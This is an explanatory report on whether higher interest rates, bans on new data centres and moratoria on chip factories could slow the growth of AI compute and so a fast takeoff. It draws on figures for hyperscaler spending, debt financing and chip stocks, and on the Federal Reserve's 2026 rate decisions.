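# Restricting AI through interest rates, data-centre bans and chip-factory moratoria, and the effect on a fast takeoff

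## Money, chips and buildings as inputs to AI progress

Modern AI systems learn by performing enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on data, which requires specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity to run them and money to pay for everything. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI, which depends on the number and quality of chips in operation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, with skilled people needed to combine the three. Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, because chips are physical objects. A government can detect a large cluster of them, count them and keep them from a particular user. A few companies also dominate key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues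 list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the policy uses of compute.

A society could slow the growth of compute in at least three ways. Its central bank could raise interest rates, making it more expensive to borrow money to build. Its local or national authorities could refuse permits for data centres, the large buildings in which the chips run. Its government could also halt the construction of fabs, the factories that make semiconductor chips. Each measure acts at a different stage of the process that turns money into AI.

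### From a dollar of finance to a running chip

The money for AI usually comes first from hyperscalers, companies that build and run very large data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the combined capital spending of five of them (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet) came to over $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2020 figure of about $97 billion. In 2026 their spending should pass $800 billion and, for the first time, exceed the cash that their operations bring in. The companies therefore increasingly use outside money, through leases, joint ventures, bonds and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, report that bond sales by AI firms roughly tripled from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025, and that private-credit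 loans to AI-related firms had reached $200 billion by 2025. Higher interest rates raise the cost of this financing, and so of the chips and buildings it pays for.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. The estimate for a 200-megawatt campus is $8.2 billion, of which about 68% goes to computing equipment, 27% to the building and 5% to additional power infrastructure. A campus of that size holds roughly 1,170 racks of chips and uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

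Most of the 68 cents goes to whoever designs the chips, often Nvidia. Nvidia owns no chip factories, or fabs, and pays a manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to produce its chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips but also rely on outside fabs. A moratorium on fabs, meaning a legal halt on building new ones, limits how many chips the world can make, however much buyers are willing to pay.

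The other 32 cents of each dollar pay for somewhere to house and power the chips. A ban on new data centres directly affects only this share, but it can make the rest of the spending useless, because chips can't run without a suitable building and a grid connection. Many existing data centres could not take current AI racks without an extensive refit, because a conventional server rack often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well over 100 and increasingly needs liquid cooling.

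The last delay is installation, which is fairly short. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money; by late 2025 that time had fallen to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI and is the source of most public figures on chip numbers.

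The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them to develop AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A restriction aimed at builders therefore affects these two developers indirectly, through the price and availability of the hardware they rent.

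### Three uses of compute

AI developers use their chips in three ways. Some chips do final training runs, the long computations that produce models for release. Some run models for users, which the industry calls inference. The rest provide experimental compute, which developers use to test research ideas in many smaller training runs, most of which never lead to a product.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference. Anthropic used a larger share for research and training. It spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of roughly $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports.

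Final training runs take up the smaller part of the research half. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three developers' research compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of the research compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs' share of actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. The sample is also small. Still, a shortage of compute would plausibly constrain research well before it made any single training run impossible, and a developer short of chips would have to choose between using them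 for research and using them to serve paying customers.

### The size of the buildout in 2026

Estimates of yearly AI investment depend on which companies are counted. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together forecast capital spending of $720 to $740 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The market researcher TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies and puts the total at $957 billion, about double the year before, as Telecompaper reported in *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Aldasoro and colleagues use a figure of $500 billion for AI-related investment worldwide.

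Estimates of AI investment as a share of GDP differ mostly because they measure different things. Aldasoro and colleagues put American spending on data centres, their equipment and factories for IT hardware at 0.8% of GDP. Epoch AI says that AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or 3% of American GDP, but this compares worldwide spending with one country's economy. The same spending is just under 1% of world output. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 3.63% of GDP for the United States over 2025 to 2032, which would make the buildout larger, relative to the economy, than the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

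Forecasts for 2030 are much further apart.

| Source | What it covers | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | US buildout | $10.3 trillion in total over 2025–2032 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, citing industry participants | AI-related investment worldwide | $3–4 trillion by 2030 |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | Over $1.5 trillion in 2027 |
| Analysts' consensus | Hyperscalers | $1.1–1.2 trillion in each year from 2027 to 2030 |

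The last row comes from a chart by the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and is the only one in which spending levels off after 2027 without any restriction. If that projection is right, interest rates or building bans would withhold less compute than under the industry's own projections, because there would be less growth to prevent. Recent revisions have been upward, though, with TrendForce raising its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

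About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An American restriction would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, at least until builders moved elsewhere.

### Stock and flow

All these sums are annual spending on new chips, which add to the stock already running. Halting construction, raising interest rates or refusing permits does not shut down data centres that are already open, and AI chips last for several years.

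Recent chip sales have been so large, however, that most of the stock is new. Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total, and the stock had tripled within the year, so around 13 million were less than a year old. Epoch AI finds that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At a steady 2.5-fold growth rate, chips from the latest two years would always make up about five sixths of the total. This is consistent with the statement in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out.

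Some arithmetic shows what this does to a restriction. Suppose one had begun in January 2026, and ignore chips that wear out:

| New chips per year from 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | Stock at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing 2.5-fold a year, as before | 53 million | 137 million |
| Flat at the 2025 level | 33 million | 47 million |
| Half the 2025 level | 27 million | 33 million |
| None | 20 million | 20 million |

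*(H100-equivalents sold to date, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.)*

If no new chips were added, the existing ones would remain, but after two years the world would have about a seventh of the compute it would otherwise have had. If the same amount of compute were added each year, the stock would still more than double in two years, but it would reach only about a third of the trend. As Epoch AI points out, flat spending could therefore keep enlarging the stock for years. Flat spending would add slightly more compute than the flat flow in the second row, because chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year.

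A strict ban on new data centres would push the flow of new usable compute towards zero wherever the ban applied, once projects under way were complete. A moratorium on new fabs would mainly keep the flow from growing, because existing fabs would continue to produce chips. Higher interest rates would reduce the flow by an amount that depends on how sensitive builders are to borrowing costs.

Even a complete halt in the supply of new chips would take a while to constrain the leading developers. The five largest (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. The rest ran things like recommendation systems for social media, image and video models, and the products of smaller AI companies. If the five could outbid all those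 users, they could more than double their compute without any new chips.

### Fast takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

People who want to slow AI down often worry that a fast takeoff might leave too little time to react. A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation and institutional schedules would not speed up to match.

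Compute is only one source of AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. They add a threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic.

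Algorithms can improve without new buildings, which raises the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would yield more capable AI on the same chips, and that AI would find the next improvement sooner. Researchers disagree about whether each round would come sooner, partly because testing an algorithm requires compute for experiments.

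### Where the idea came from

The proposal to restrict chip factories began as a way to delay the emulation of human brains on computers. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law* that regulating fabs, which are few and extremely expensive, could do this. Branwen expected brain emulation to depend on powerful hardware and AI written from scratch to depend more on clever algorithms, so slower hardware would have favoured AI in the race between them. The deep-learning systems that came to dominate AI turned out to need a great deal of hardware, so regulating fabs became a possible way to slow AI too.

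Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the broader case for considering a slowdown. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. The essay gives less funding for AI as an example of what slowing could mean, and less compute, through regulation of production and trade, as one way to bring it about. Grace did not claim to know that any of this should happen, but argued that "probably" is the sensible first guess and that the option deserved serious thought before anyone discarded it.

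Much of the essay argues against the belief that valuable technologies are unstoppable. Grace lists cases, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research, where caution or ethics kept research or use far below what was possible. Countries held back on human cloning without any explicit agreement between them. Grace also criticises the habit of treating every economic incentive as infinitely strong and every temporary delay as worthless, when "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities."

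The essay also raises the objection that restraint might slow the more careful countries and companies while reckless ones caught up. It might also gain only a few years. And faster progress now could mean slower progress later, when the pace matters more, in which case holding back today would be a mistake. Grace's examples show that societies sometimes choose not to pursue valuable technologies. They are weaker evidence that societies can stop an investment boom already under way, with trillions of dollars planned and large parts of the stock market depending on it.

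That leaves two questions about dearer money, data-centre bans and fab moratoria. Would a society do this? And if it did, would it work?

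## How higher interest rates reach AI investment

A central bank sets the policy rate, which governs very short-term lending between banks. Data-centre builders borrow for years at a time, at considerably higher rates. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, describes two steps, in which the policy rate moves market interest rates and market rates move spending. How much of a change in the policy rate reaches a borrower depends on the spread, the gap between the policy rate and the rate that borrower pays, which widens when lenders become nervous or run short of funds. Lenzu's equation for total spending adds the spread to the interest rate, so a one-point rise in either has the same effect. Central banks have much less influence over the spread than over the policy rate.

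### From the policy rate to the cost of a loan

In October 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its policy rate at 3.75% to 4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*. Investment-grade companies, which lenders consider fairly safe, were paying almost 0.8 percentage points more than the US government on their bonds, according to Brill (2026) in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*. Data-centre developers were paying up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for their projects, according to Dong Jing (董静) in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom* that loans from private-credit funds to AI-related companies carried an average spread of 6.2 percentage points over a short-term benchmark. With the benchmark near 4%, such a loan costs about 10%.

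Yields on long bonds depend on the policy rate investors expect over the life of the bond, plus a premium for tying money up, so an increase in the policy rate that everyone foresaw may hardly move them. AI borrowing also affects these yields. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Dallas Fed started from Wall Street's estimate of $300 billion in investment-grade AI bonds for 2026. They calculated that this borrowing could add as much long-term interest-rate risk to the market as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of what the US Treasury supplies. They also found that long-term yields had moved in ways that fit this explanation. AI builders therefore probably push up their own borrowing costs, so the fact that interest rates and AI spending rise together does not show that rates have no effect on spending.

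A rise in rates mostly affects new loans. Hyperscalers' bonds largely run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A company that sold such a bond in 2025 keeps its old rate until the bond matures. Private lenders usually prefer a floating rate, which moves with market rates. De Vere and colleagues expect data-centre owners to exchange most of these floating payments for fixed ones through contracts called swaps. A floating-rate borrower without a swap pays more almost at once. Borrowers with swaps or fixed-rate bonds pay the new rate when they refinance. Private-credit loans to AI-related companies last 4.7 years on average.

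### The yearly cost of a chip and of a building

Economists measure the effect of interest rates on investment through the user cost of capital, the cost of having a machine for one year. Leaving taxes aside, it is

user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate).

Suppose a company borrows 100 at 8% to buy chips, and the chips lose 25% of their value in a year. At the end of the year the company has paid 8 in interest and owns chips worth 75, so using them has cost 33. At 10% interest, the cost would be 35. A building bought for the same amount that loses 4% of its value a year would cost 12 at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one.

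| Per 100 invested | Cost at 8% | Cost at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, losing 25% a year | 33 | 35 | 6% |
| Building, losing 4% a year | 12 | 14 | 17% |
| Whole data centre, three quarters equipment | 27.75 | 29.75 | 7% |

The split in the last row is a rule of thumb from Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, and is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. Two points is a large change, since the Federal Reserve usually moves rates by a quarter point at a time. A quarter-point rise, passed on in full, would add less than 1% to the yearly cost of the chips and about 2% to the yearly cost of the building.

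Interest adds the same 2 in every row, but it is a small part of the cost of something that wears out or goes out of date quickly. Houses last even longer than data centres, so interest makes up most of their yearly cost. The stock of chips also turns over faster than the stock of houses. If builders add 1% to the stock of houses each year and higher rates reduce the number of houses people want by 2%, the surplus equals two years of additions, and building can collapse. Chips sold in 2025 made up about two thirds of all AI chips at the end of that year, so a 2% cut in the number of chips companies want to own would reduce a year's purchases by only about 3%.

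Expected falls in chip prices weaken the effect further if the 25% loss covers only wear and ageing. The full formula then adds the expected yearly fall in the price of an equivalent new chip, because a buyer who waits a year pays less. If chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, as they historically have, the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 23%. The yearly cost of chips then rises from about 56 to 58, an increase of less than 4%. If the 25% loss already includes the arrival of better chips, adding the price fall would count it twice, and the increase is still 6%.

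The true depreciation rates are uncertain. According to De Vere and colleagues, large technology companies write off their chips over five or six years, or 17% to 20% a year, and their physical infrastructure over 10 to 15 years or more. Cooling and power equipment wears out sooner than walls. If a building and its fittings lost 8% of their value a year, a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would add an eighth to their cost rather than a sixth.

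For an AI company, beliefs about how long chips stay useful can matter more than the interest rate. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), AI infrastructure pays for itself if yearly revenue covers the purchase price divided by the useful life, plus operating costs such as power and staff, plus the interest rate times the capital invested. For 100 spent on chips, shortening the assumed life from five years to four raises the yearly share of the purchase price from 20 to 25, while a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates adds 2 to the yearly cost.

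### How much less companies would build

The user cost shows how much more expensive compute becomes, but the effect on purchases depends on how strongly companies react. Chirinko, Fazzari and Meyer (1999), in *How Responsive Is Business Capital Formation to Its User Cost?*, followed several thousand American companies through the 1980s and compared changes in each company's investment and user cost. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.25, meaning that a 10% rise in user cost reduces the capital a company wants by about 2.5%. A common textbook assumption about production implies an elasticity of 1.

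Applied to a whole data centre, these figures imply that a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would reduce the desired stock of AI hardware by 2% to 7%. While the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, that is about one to four weeks of growth. The estimate comes from ordinary companies in another era, so it is only a rough guide to AI. Still, the elasticity would have to be many times larger for the direct cost of borrowing to delay AI by even half a year.

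Surveys of managers also suggest a weak response. In *The Insensitivity of Investment to Interest Rates*, Sharpe and Suarez (2014) analysed a 2012 survey of more than 500 chief financial officers about how a change in borrowing costs would affect their investment plans. Most said that a fall in rates would make no difference, and they were only somewhat more responsive to a rise. Companies that did not expect to borrow and companies that expected fast revenue growth were less responsive than others. Until recently, the hyperscalers fitted both descriptions.

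The evidence on AI investment is cruder. *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers*, by the investment company Apollo, compares office and data-centre construction after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022. Office construction soon fell, while data-centre construction kept surging because investors expected AI to earn more than the higher cost of capital. Apollo's *Fed Fighting FOMO* reports that when rates rose again in 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of AI spending for 2027.

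Neither comparison shows what companies would have built at lower rates. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so demand for AI took off while rates were rising. Offices are also a poor benchmark, since working from home was emptying them at the same time. Apollo's charts are good evidence that expected profits raised investment more than higher interest rates reduced it, but they don't show that higher rates had no effect.

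A chip shortage could hide part of the effect of higher interest rates. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues point out that investment by AI firms has far outrun investment by chipmakers and has pushed up the prices of AI equipment. When buyers want more chips than factories can supply, losing a few buyers may only shorten the queue or lower the price, and the factories still sell everything they make. A rate rise would then have to remove the excess demand before it reduced the number of chips going into service.

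### Who pays for the buildout

The hyperscalers used to pay for most of their building with their own cash, but some now fall far short. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Oracle earned $23.1 billion and spent $28.5 billion. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short. Brill, who manages bond portfolios that may include these companies' debt, expects the hyperscalers' combined shortfall to reach about $200 billion in 2027 and disappear by 2029. The forecast assumes that spending grows more slowly and earnings keep rising fast.

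Bonds cover much of the gap. AI firms raised $243 billion this way in 2025, about 8% of what non-financial companies raised worldwide. In 2026, Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds by late November, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. Microsoft was the only large hyperscaler to issue none. The Federal Reserve's broader count, which includes all debt connected with advanced computing, had passed $680 billion for 2026 by October. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* that such borrowers issued about 31% of non-financial companies' investment-grade debt in 2026, up from under 6% in 2023.

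Private-credit funds, which hold $200 billion in loans to AI-related firms, also lend to companies set up for a single project. Typically, such a company builds and owns a data centre, using some money from investors and borrowing the rest. A hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the rent repays the debt. This keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's own accounts. Lichtenberg reports that seven large technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun. They had also made more than $2 trillion in other commitments to pay for capacity whether or not they use it, or to guarantee the future value of equipment. These sums cover many years of payments, so adding them to today's debt would exaggerate what the companies owe.

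AI laboratories depend on outside money in a different way, because they need it to cover losses and planned growth. Fortune (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing, or 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so it was spending about two dollars for each dollar it earned. Without new investors, Anthropic could come close to covering its current costs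 but could not fund the growth it has committed to, and OpenAI could do neither.

| Group | Main sources of money | First effect of higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own cash, and leases | Very little |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | Their own cash, then bonds | New bonds cost more |
| Oracle | Its own cash and heavier borrowing | New debt costs more, and lenders worry sooner |
| Data-centre developers and small cloud companies | Project bonds, private credit, high-yield bonds | Some new projects lose their funding |
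| OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue and outside investors | Dearer rented compute and harder fundraising |

A rate rise would hurt the developers and small cloud companies first, because they borrow the most relative to what they earn, already pay the highest rates and often need a new loan for each site. An early sign of this came in October 2026, when investors worried about the rising debt of CoreWeave, a cloud company with a low credit rating, sold its bonds heavily, and the alarm spread through credit markets. Insurance against default by Meta and Oracle also became much more expensive, Dong reports. Across the wider market, however, investment-grade spreads changed little over a longer period that included October, and spreads on riskier bonds widened slightly, according to Fan Zhijing (樊志菁, 2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report.

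A developer whose tenant is a hyperscaler has some protection, because lenders are relying on the hyperscaler's rent. If a weak developer drops out, a stronger company may buy the chips. The two leading laboratories, which rent compute, could then lose a supplier without the world losing any compute.

### Do AI spenders barely feel interest rates?

Lichtenberg wrote in November 2026 that the companies spending on AI "barely feel" interest rates. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, called AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". He thought the Federal Reserve could offset that demand only by bringing other parts of the economy close to recession, which would hurt small businesses and people with mortgages and car loans.

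Higher rates might even help AI builders a little. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* describes how higher rates hold down housing and some other construction. Data centres bid up the cost of building materials and labour, and a housing slump leaves more of both for them.

The economist Menzie Chinn makes the case against Donovan in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, based on the shift to debt. Companies usually spend their own cash first because it is cheap and its cost barely changes with market rates. Once investment exceeds cash flow, they must borrow for each additional project, which then has to earn more than the bond yield. Chinn argues that AI spending looked immune to high rates when companies funded it themselves, but may be less so now.

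Chinn is right about the direction, but the interest bill is still small. If the hyperscalers borrowed $200 billion in 2027 to cover their whole expected shortfall, rates two percentage points higher would add $4 billion a year in interest. That is about half a percent of the more than $720 billion that four of them alone planned to spend in 2026. Their debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion.

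The shift to debt matters more because lenders can refuse. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley projects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide through 2028 and expects about half to need outside financing. Brill reports that lenders now want faster repayment, more collateral and stronger leases, and prefer finished data centres to ones still under construction. These terms can stop a project that could easily have afforded another percentage point of interest, and they most affect new construction. Lichtenberg and Donovan are therefore mostly right about how ordinary rate rises affect hyperscalers, but wrong about developers.

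### Share prices

Higher interest rates also lower share prices, because they reduce what future profits are worth today. At 8% a year, a profit of 100 due in ten years is worth about 46 now. At 10% it is worth about 39, or 17% less. The same rise in rates takes less than 4% off the value of a profit due in two years. Investors in AI companies are paying largely for profits they expect far in the future, so these shares should be unusually sensitive to rates. But optimism about AI can easily outweigh this effect, as it did after 2022.

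Apollo's *AI Boom* argues that rate rises did not slow data centres because the rising shares of seven large technology companies ultimately finance them. But hyperscalers rarely sell new shares to pay for buildings, and Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees explain that doing so would be costly and would dilute existing owners. Their money comes from customers and lenders. A high share price helps indirectly, since managers take it as a sign that investors approve of the spending, and lenders are reassured that the company is worth far more than it owes. Brill notes that investors used to welcome announcements of larger budgets and now worry more about what the spending does to cash flow and debt.

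If a company depends on outside investment, a lower valuation directly reduces what it can spend. Suppose an AI laboratory sells 5% of itself for $10 billion and spends the money on compute. If its valuation halves, selling the same 5% raises $5 billion, which buys half as much compute. By comparison, the two-point rise in interest rates from the earlier example would make its chips only 6% more expensive.

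A fall could also spread. Chip designers and hyperscalers own shares in some of their own customers, and chip designers often guarantee the resale value of the chips that back a customer's loan. If demand disappoints, a supplier can simultaneously lose sales, lose money on its shares and have to pay out on its guarantees. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers, including utilities. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that such opaque financing can worsen a sell-off because investors struggle to tell where the risk lies. AI firms made up 40% of the value of the American stock market in 2025, up from 24% in 2022, so a sharp fall would also make many households poorer and reduce their spending.

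Lenders and shareholders already seem to disagree about AI. In a bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found that private-credit funds charge AI-related companies almost the same spread as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, as if AI were an average risk. But share prices imply extraordinary profits, so either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees also compare earlier investment booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. Economic growth was on average more than one percentage point lower after these booms ended. The sharpest slowdown followed the American dot-com boom, which was fairly small relative to the economy but ended in a stock-market crash. In a BIS study, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul models AI companies as rivals for a few dominant positions, which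 leads them to commit too much too early. Larger booms lead to deeper busts in this model, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*.

A bust could matter even if chip purchases continued. If yearly additions stayed flat, the stock of chips after two years would be about a third of its trend level. By comparison, the direct effect of a two-point rate rise was a loss of a few weeks of growth.

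Interest rates are therefore a difficult tool for slowing AI investment. A moderate rise may do almost nothing, while a slightly larger one, or the same one when markets are nervous, may set off a crash. Lenzu warns that tightening could coincide with a sudden retreat by non-bank lenders and move spreads far more than the original change in policy. Gomes adds that higher rates might expose debts that the Federal Reserve does not yet understand. A central bank could perhaps trigger a fall in AI shares, but it could not choose the size of the fall or confine it to AI.

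### How long it takes

Share prices and bond yields move within minutes of an interest-rate decision, and often before it, because traders try to anticipate it. New borrowers face the higher rate within days or weeks. Spending changes much later, because companies have already ordered chips, signed leases and begun construction. Using American data, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005) found in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy* that the effect of an unexpected change in the policy rate on investment builds gradually, peaks after about a year and a half and fades after about three years.

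If AI followed the same pattern, a rate rise in January 2027 would reduce spending most in mid-2028. By then the stock of AI chips, growing 2.5-fold a year, would have almost quadrupled. Developers that must borrow for each new site would cut back sooner. Hyperscalers might take longer, because they have committed to pay for much of their future capacity whether they use it or not.

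## Whether central banks would tighten against an AI boom

No central bank has a duty to slow down a technology. American law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and its officials take stable prices to mean inflation of 2% a year. They raise interest rates when they think spending is growing faster than the economy can produce, because that pushes prices up. An AI boom can add to that spending, so a central bank may tighten partly because of AI. But its aim would be to lower inflation, and any slowing of AI would be a side effect. It would count a fall in inflation as a success even if AI investment kept growing.

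### The Federal Reserve's decisions in 2026

The Federal Reserve started 2026 with its policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, after cutting it by 0.75 percentage points in late 2025. Nineteen officials discuss the rate, and 12 of them vote on it. In January several were open to raising it if inflation stayed high, while others leaned towards more cuts, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. By late April, after war with Iran had pushed up energy prices, a majority thought a rise might be necessary, according to Axios' *Most Fed officials see rate hikes if inflation stays high, minutes show* (2026).

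AI became part of the debate over raising interest rates in June. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that month put core inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, at 3.3%. Staff economists attributed its rise over the year partly to AI, alongside tariffs and the war. Many officials expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of electricity and technology products. Most officials could imagine inflation staying high because of AI demand, the war or tariffs, and almost all of those thought higher rates would then probably be necessary. All 12 voters still chose not to raise rates yet.

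In July, several officials thought that AI had raised only certain prices, while several others believed it was already increasing demand across the economy or soon would, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes of that meeting. The difference matters because central banks usually tolerate a jump in a few prices, such as those of chips and steel, but respond when prices rise generally. The committee held rates again, this time by nine votes to three, according to SentiSense's *Fed minutes reveal officials leaning toward a rate hike* (2026). All three dissenters wanted an immediate increase.

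On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise the rate to between 3.75% and 4%, the first increase in three years (Roytburg, 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*). Kevin Warsh, who had become chairman in the spring, gave the reasons in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). He said that inflation had been above target for more than five years and was probably about 3.6% in August, and that it would be hard to call financial conditions restrictive. He also cited business investment as a sign of the economy's strength. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributed the inflation to soaring energy prices.

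The bond market may have forced the decision. The economist Robin Brooks argues in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (2026) that long-term interest rates rose so much after the July meeting that Warsh had to take a tougher line on inflation to calm investors.

The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in October, with two members voting for a rise. The minutes of that meeting went further on AI than June's. Lichtenberg quotes them as saying that demand for AI-related products was "continuing to strain supply", and that several officials saw price pressure spreading beyond the industries that data-centre construction directly affects. According to a Chinese summary of the minutes, many of those who preferred to wait wanted to find out, among other things, whether demand from AI investment would last. But *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the "vast majority" also feared that inflation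 could persist even if the effects of AI, tariffs and petrol prices all faded. The Federal Reserve would therefore probably have considered raising rates in 2026 even without an AI boom.

Shortly before the Federal Reserve's meeting of 8 and 9 December, traders saw a 96% chance of another quarter-point rise, to between 4% and 4.25%, according to the financial writer Mark Hamrick. International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026) reported that economists also thought a further rise was likely in early 2027. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said officials should consider a half-point rise if inflation ran hot. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, which was a reason for caution.

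These are small steps. In *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*, the consultancy EY says it thinks the core of the committee wants to reverse some or all of the 0.75-point cut of late 2025. If a two-point rise would set back AI hardware growth by one to four weeks, a 0.75-point rise would set it back by roughly three to ten days. EY also expects little effect on AI investment, and would prefer to avoid a series of rate rises.

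President Trump wants lower rates, and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that the September rise put Warsh at risk of conflict with Trump, who had chosen him. Trump has also tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the two October dissenters, though the Supreme Court has let her stay while the case continues. A president who could replace governors at will might prevent even this modest tightening.

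### Does a productivity boom call for higher rates?

Before becoming chairman, Warsh argued that AI justified low interest rates because it would let the economy produce more with the same workers, so spending could grow quickly without pushing up prices. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, replied in the spring of 2026 that this depends on whether people see the productivity gains coming (Axios, *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*, 2026). If the gains come as a surprise, supply grows before spending does, and inflation falls. If everyone expects them, companies start building and shareholders start spending before the extra output exists. A data-centre project bids up the wages of air-conditioning contractors today, and an investor whose Nvidia shares have risen buys a boat. Goolsbee concluded that rates might have to rise early to avoid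 larger increases later.

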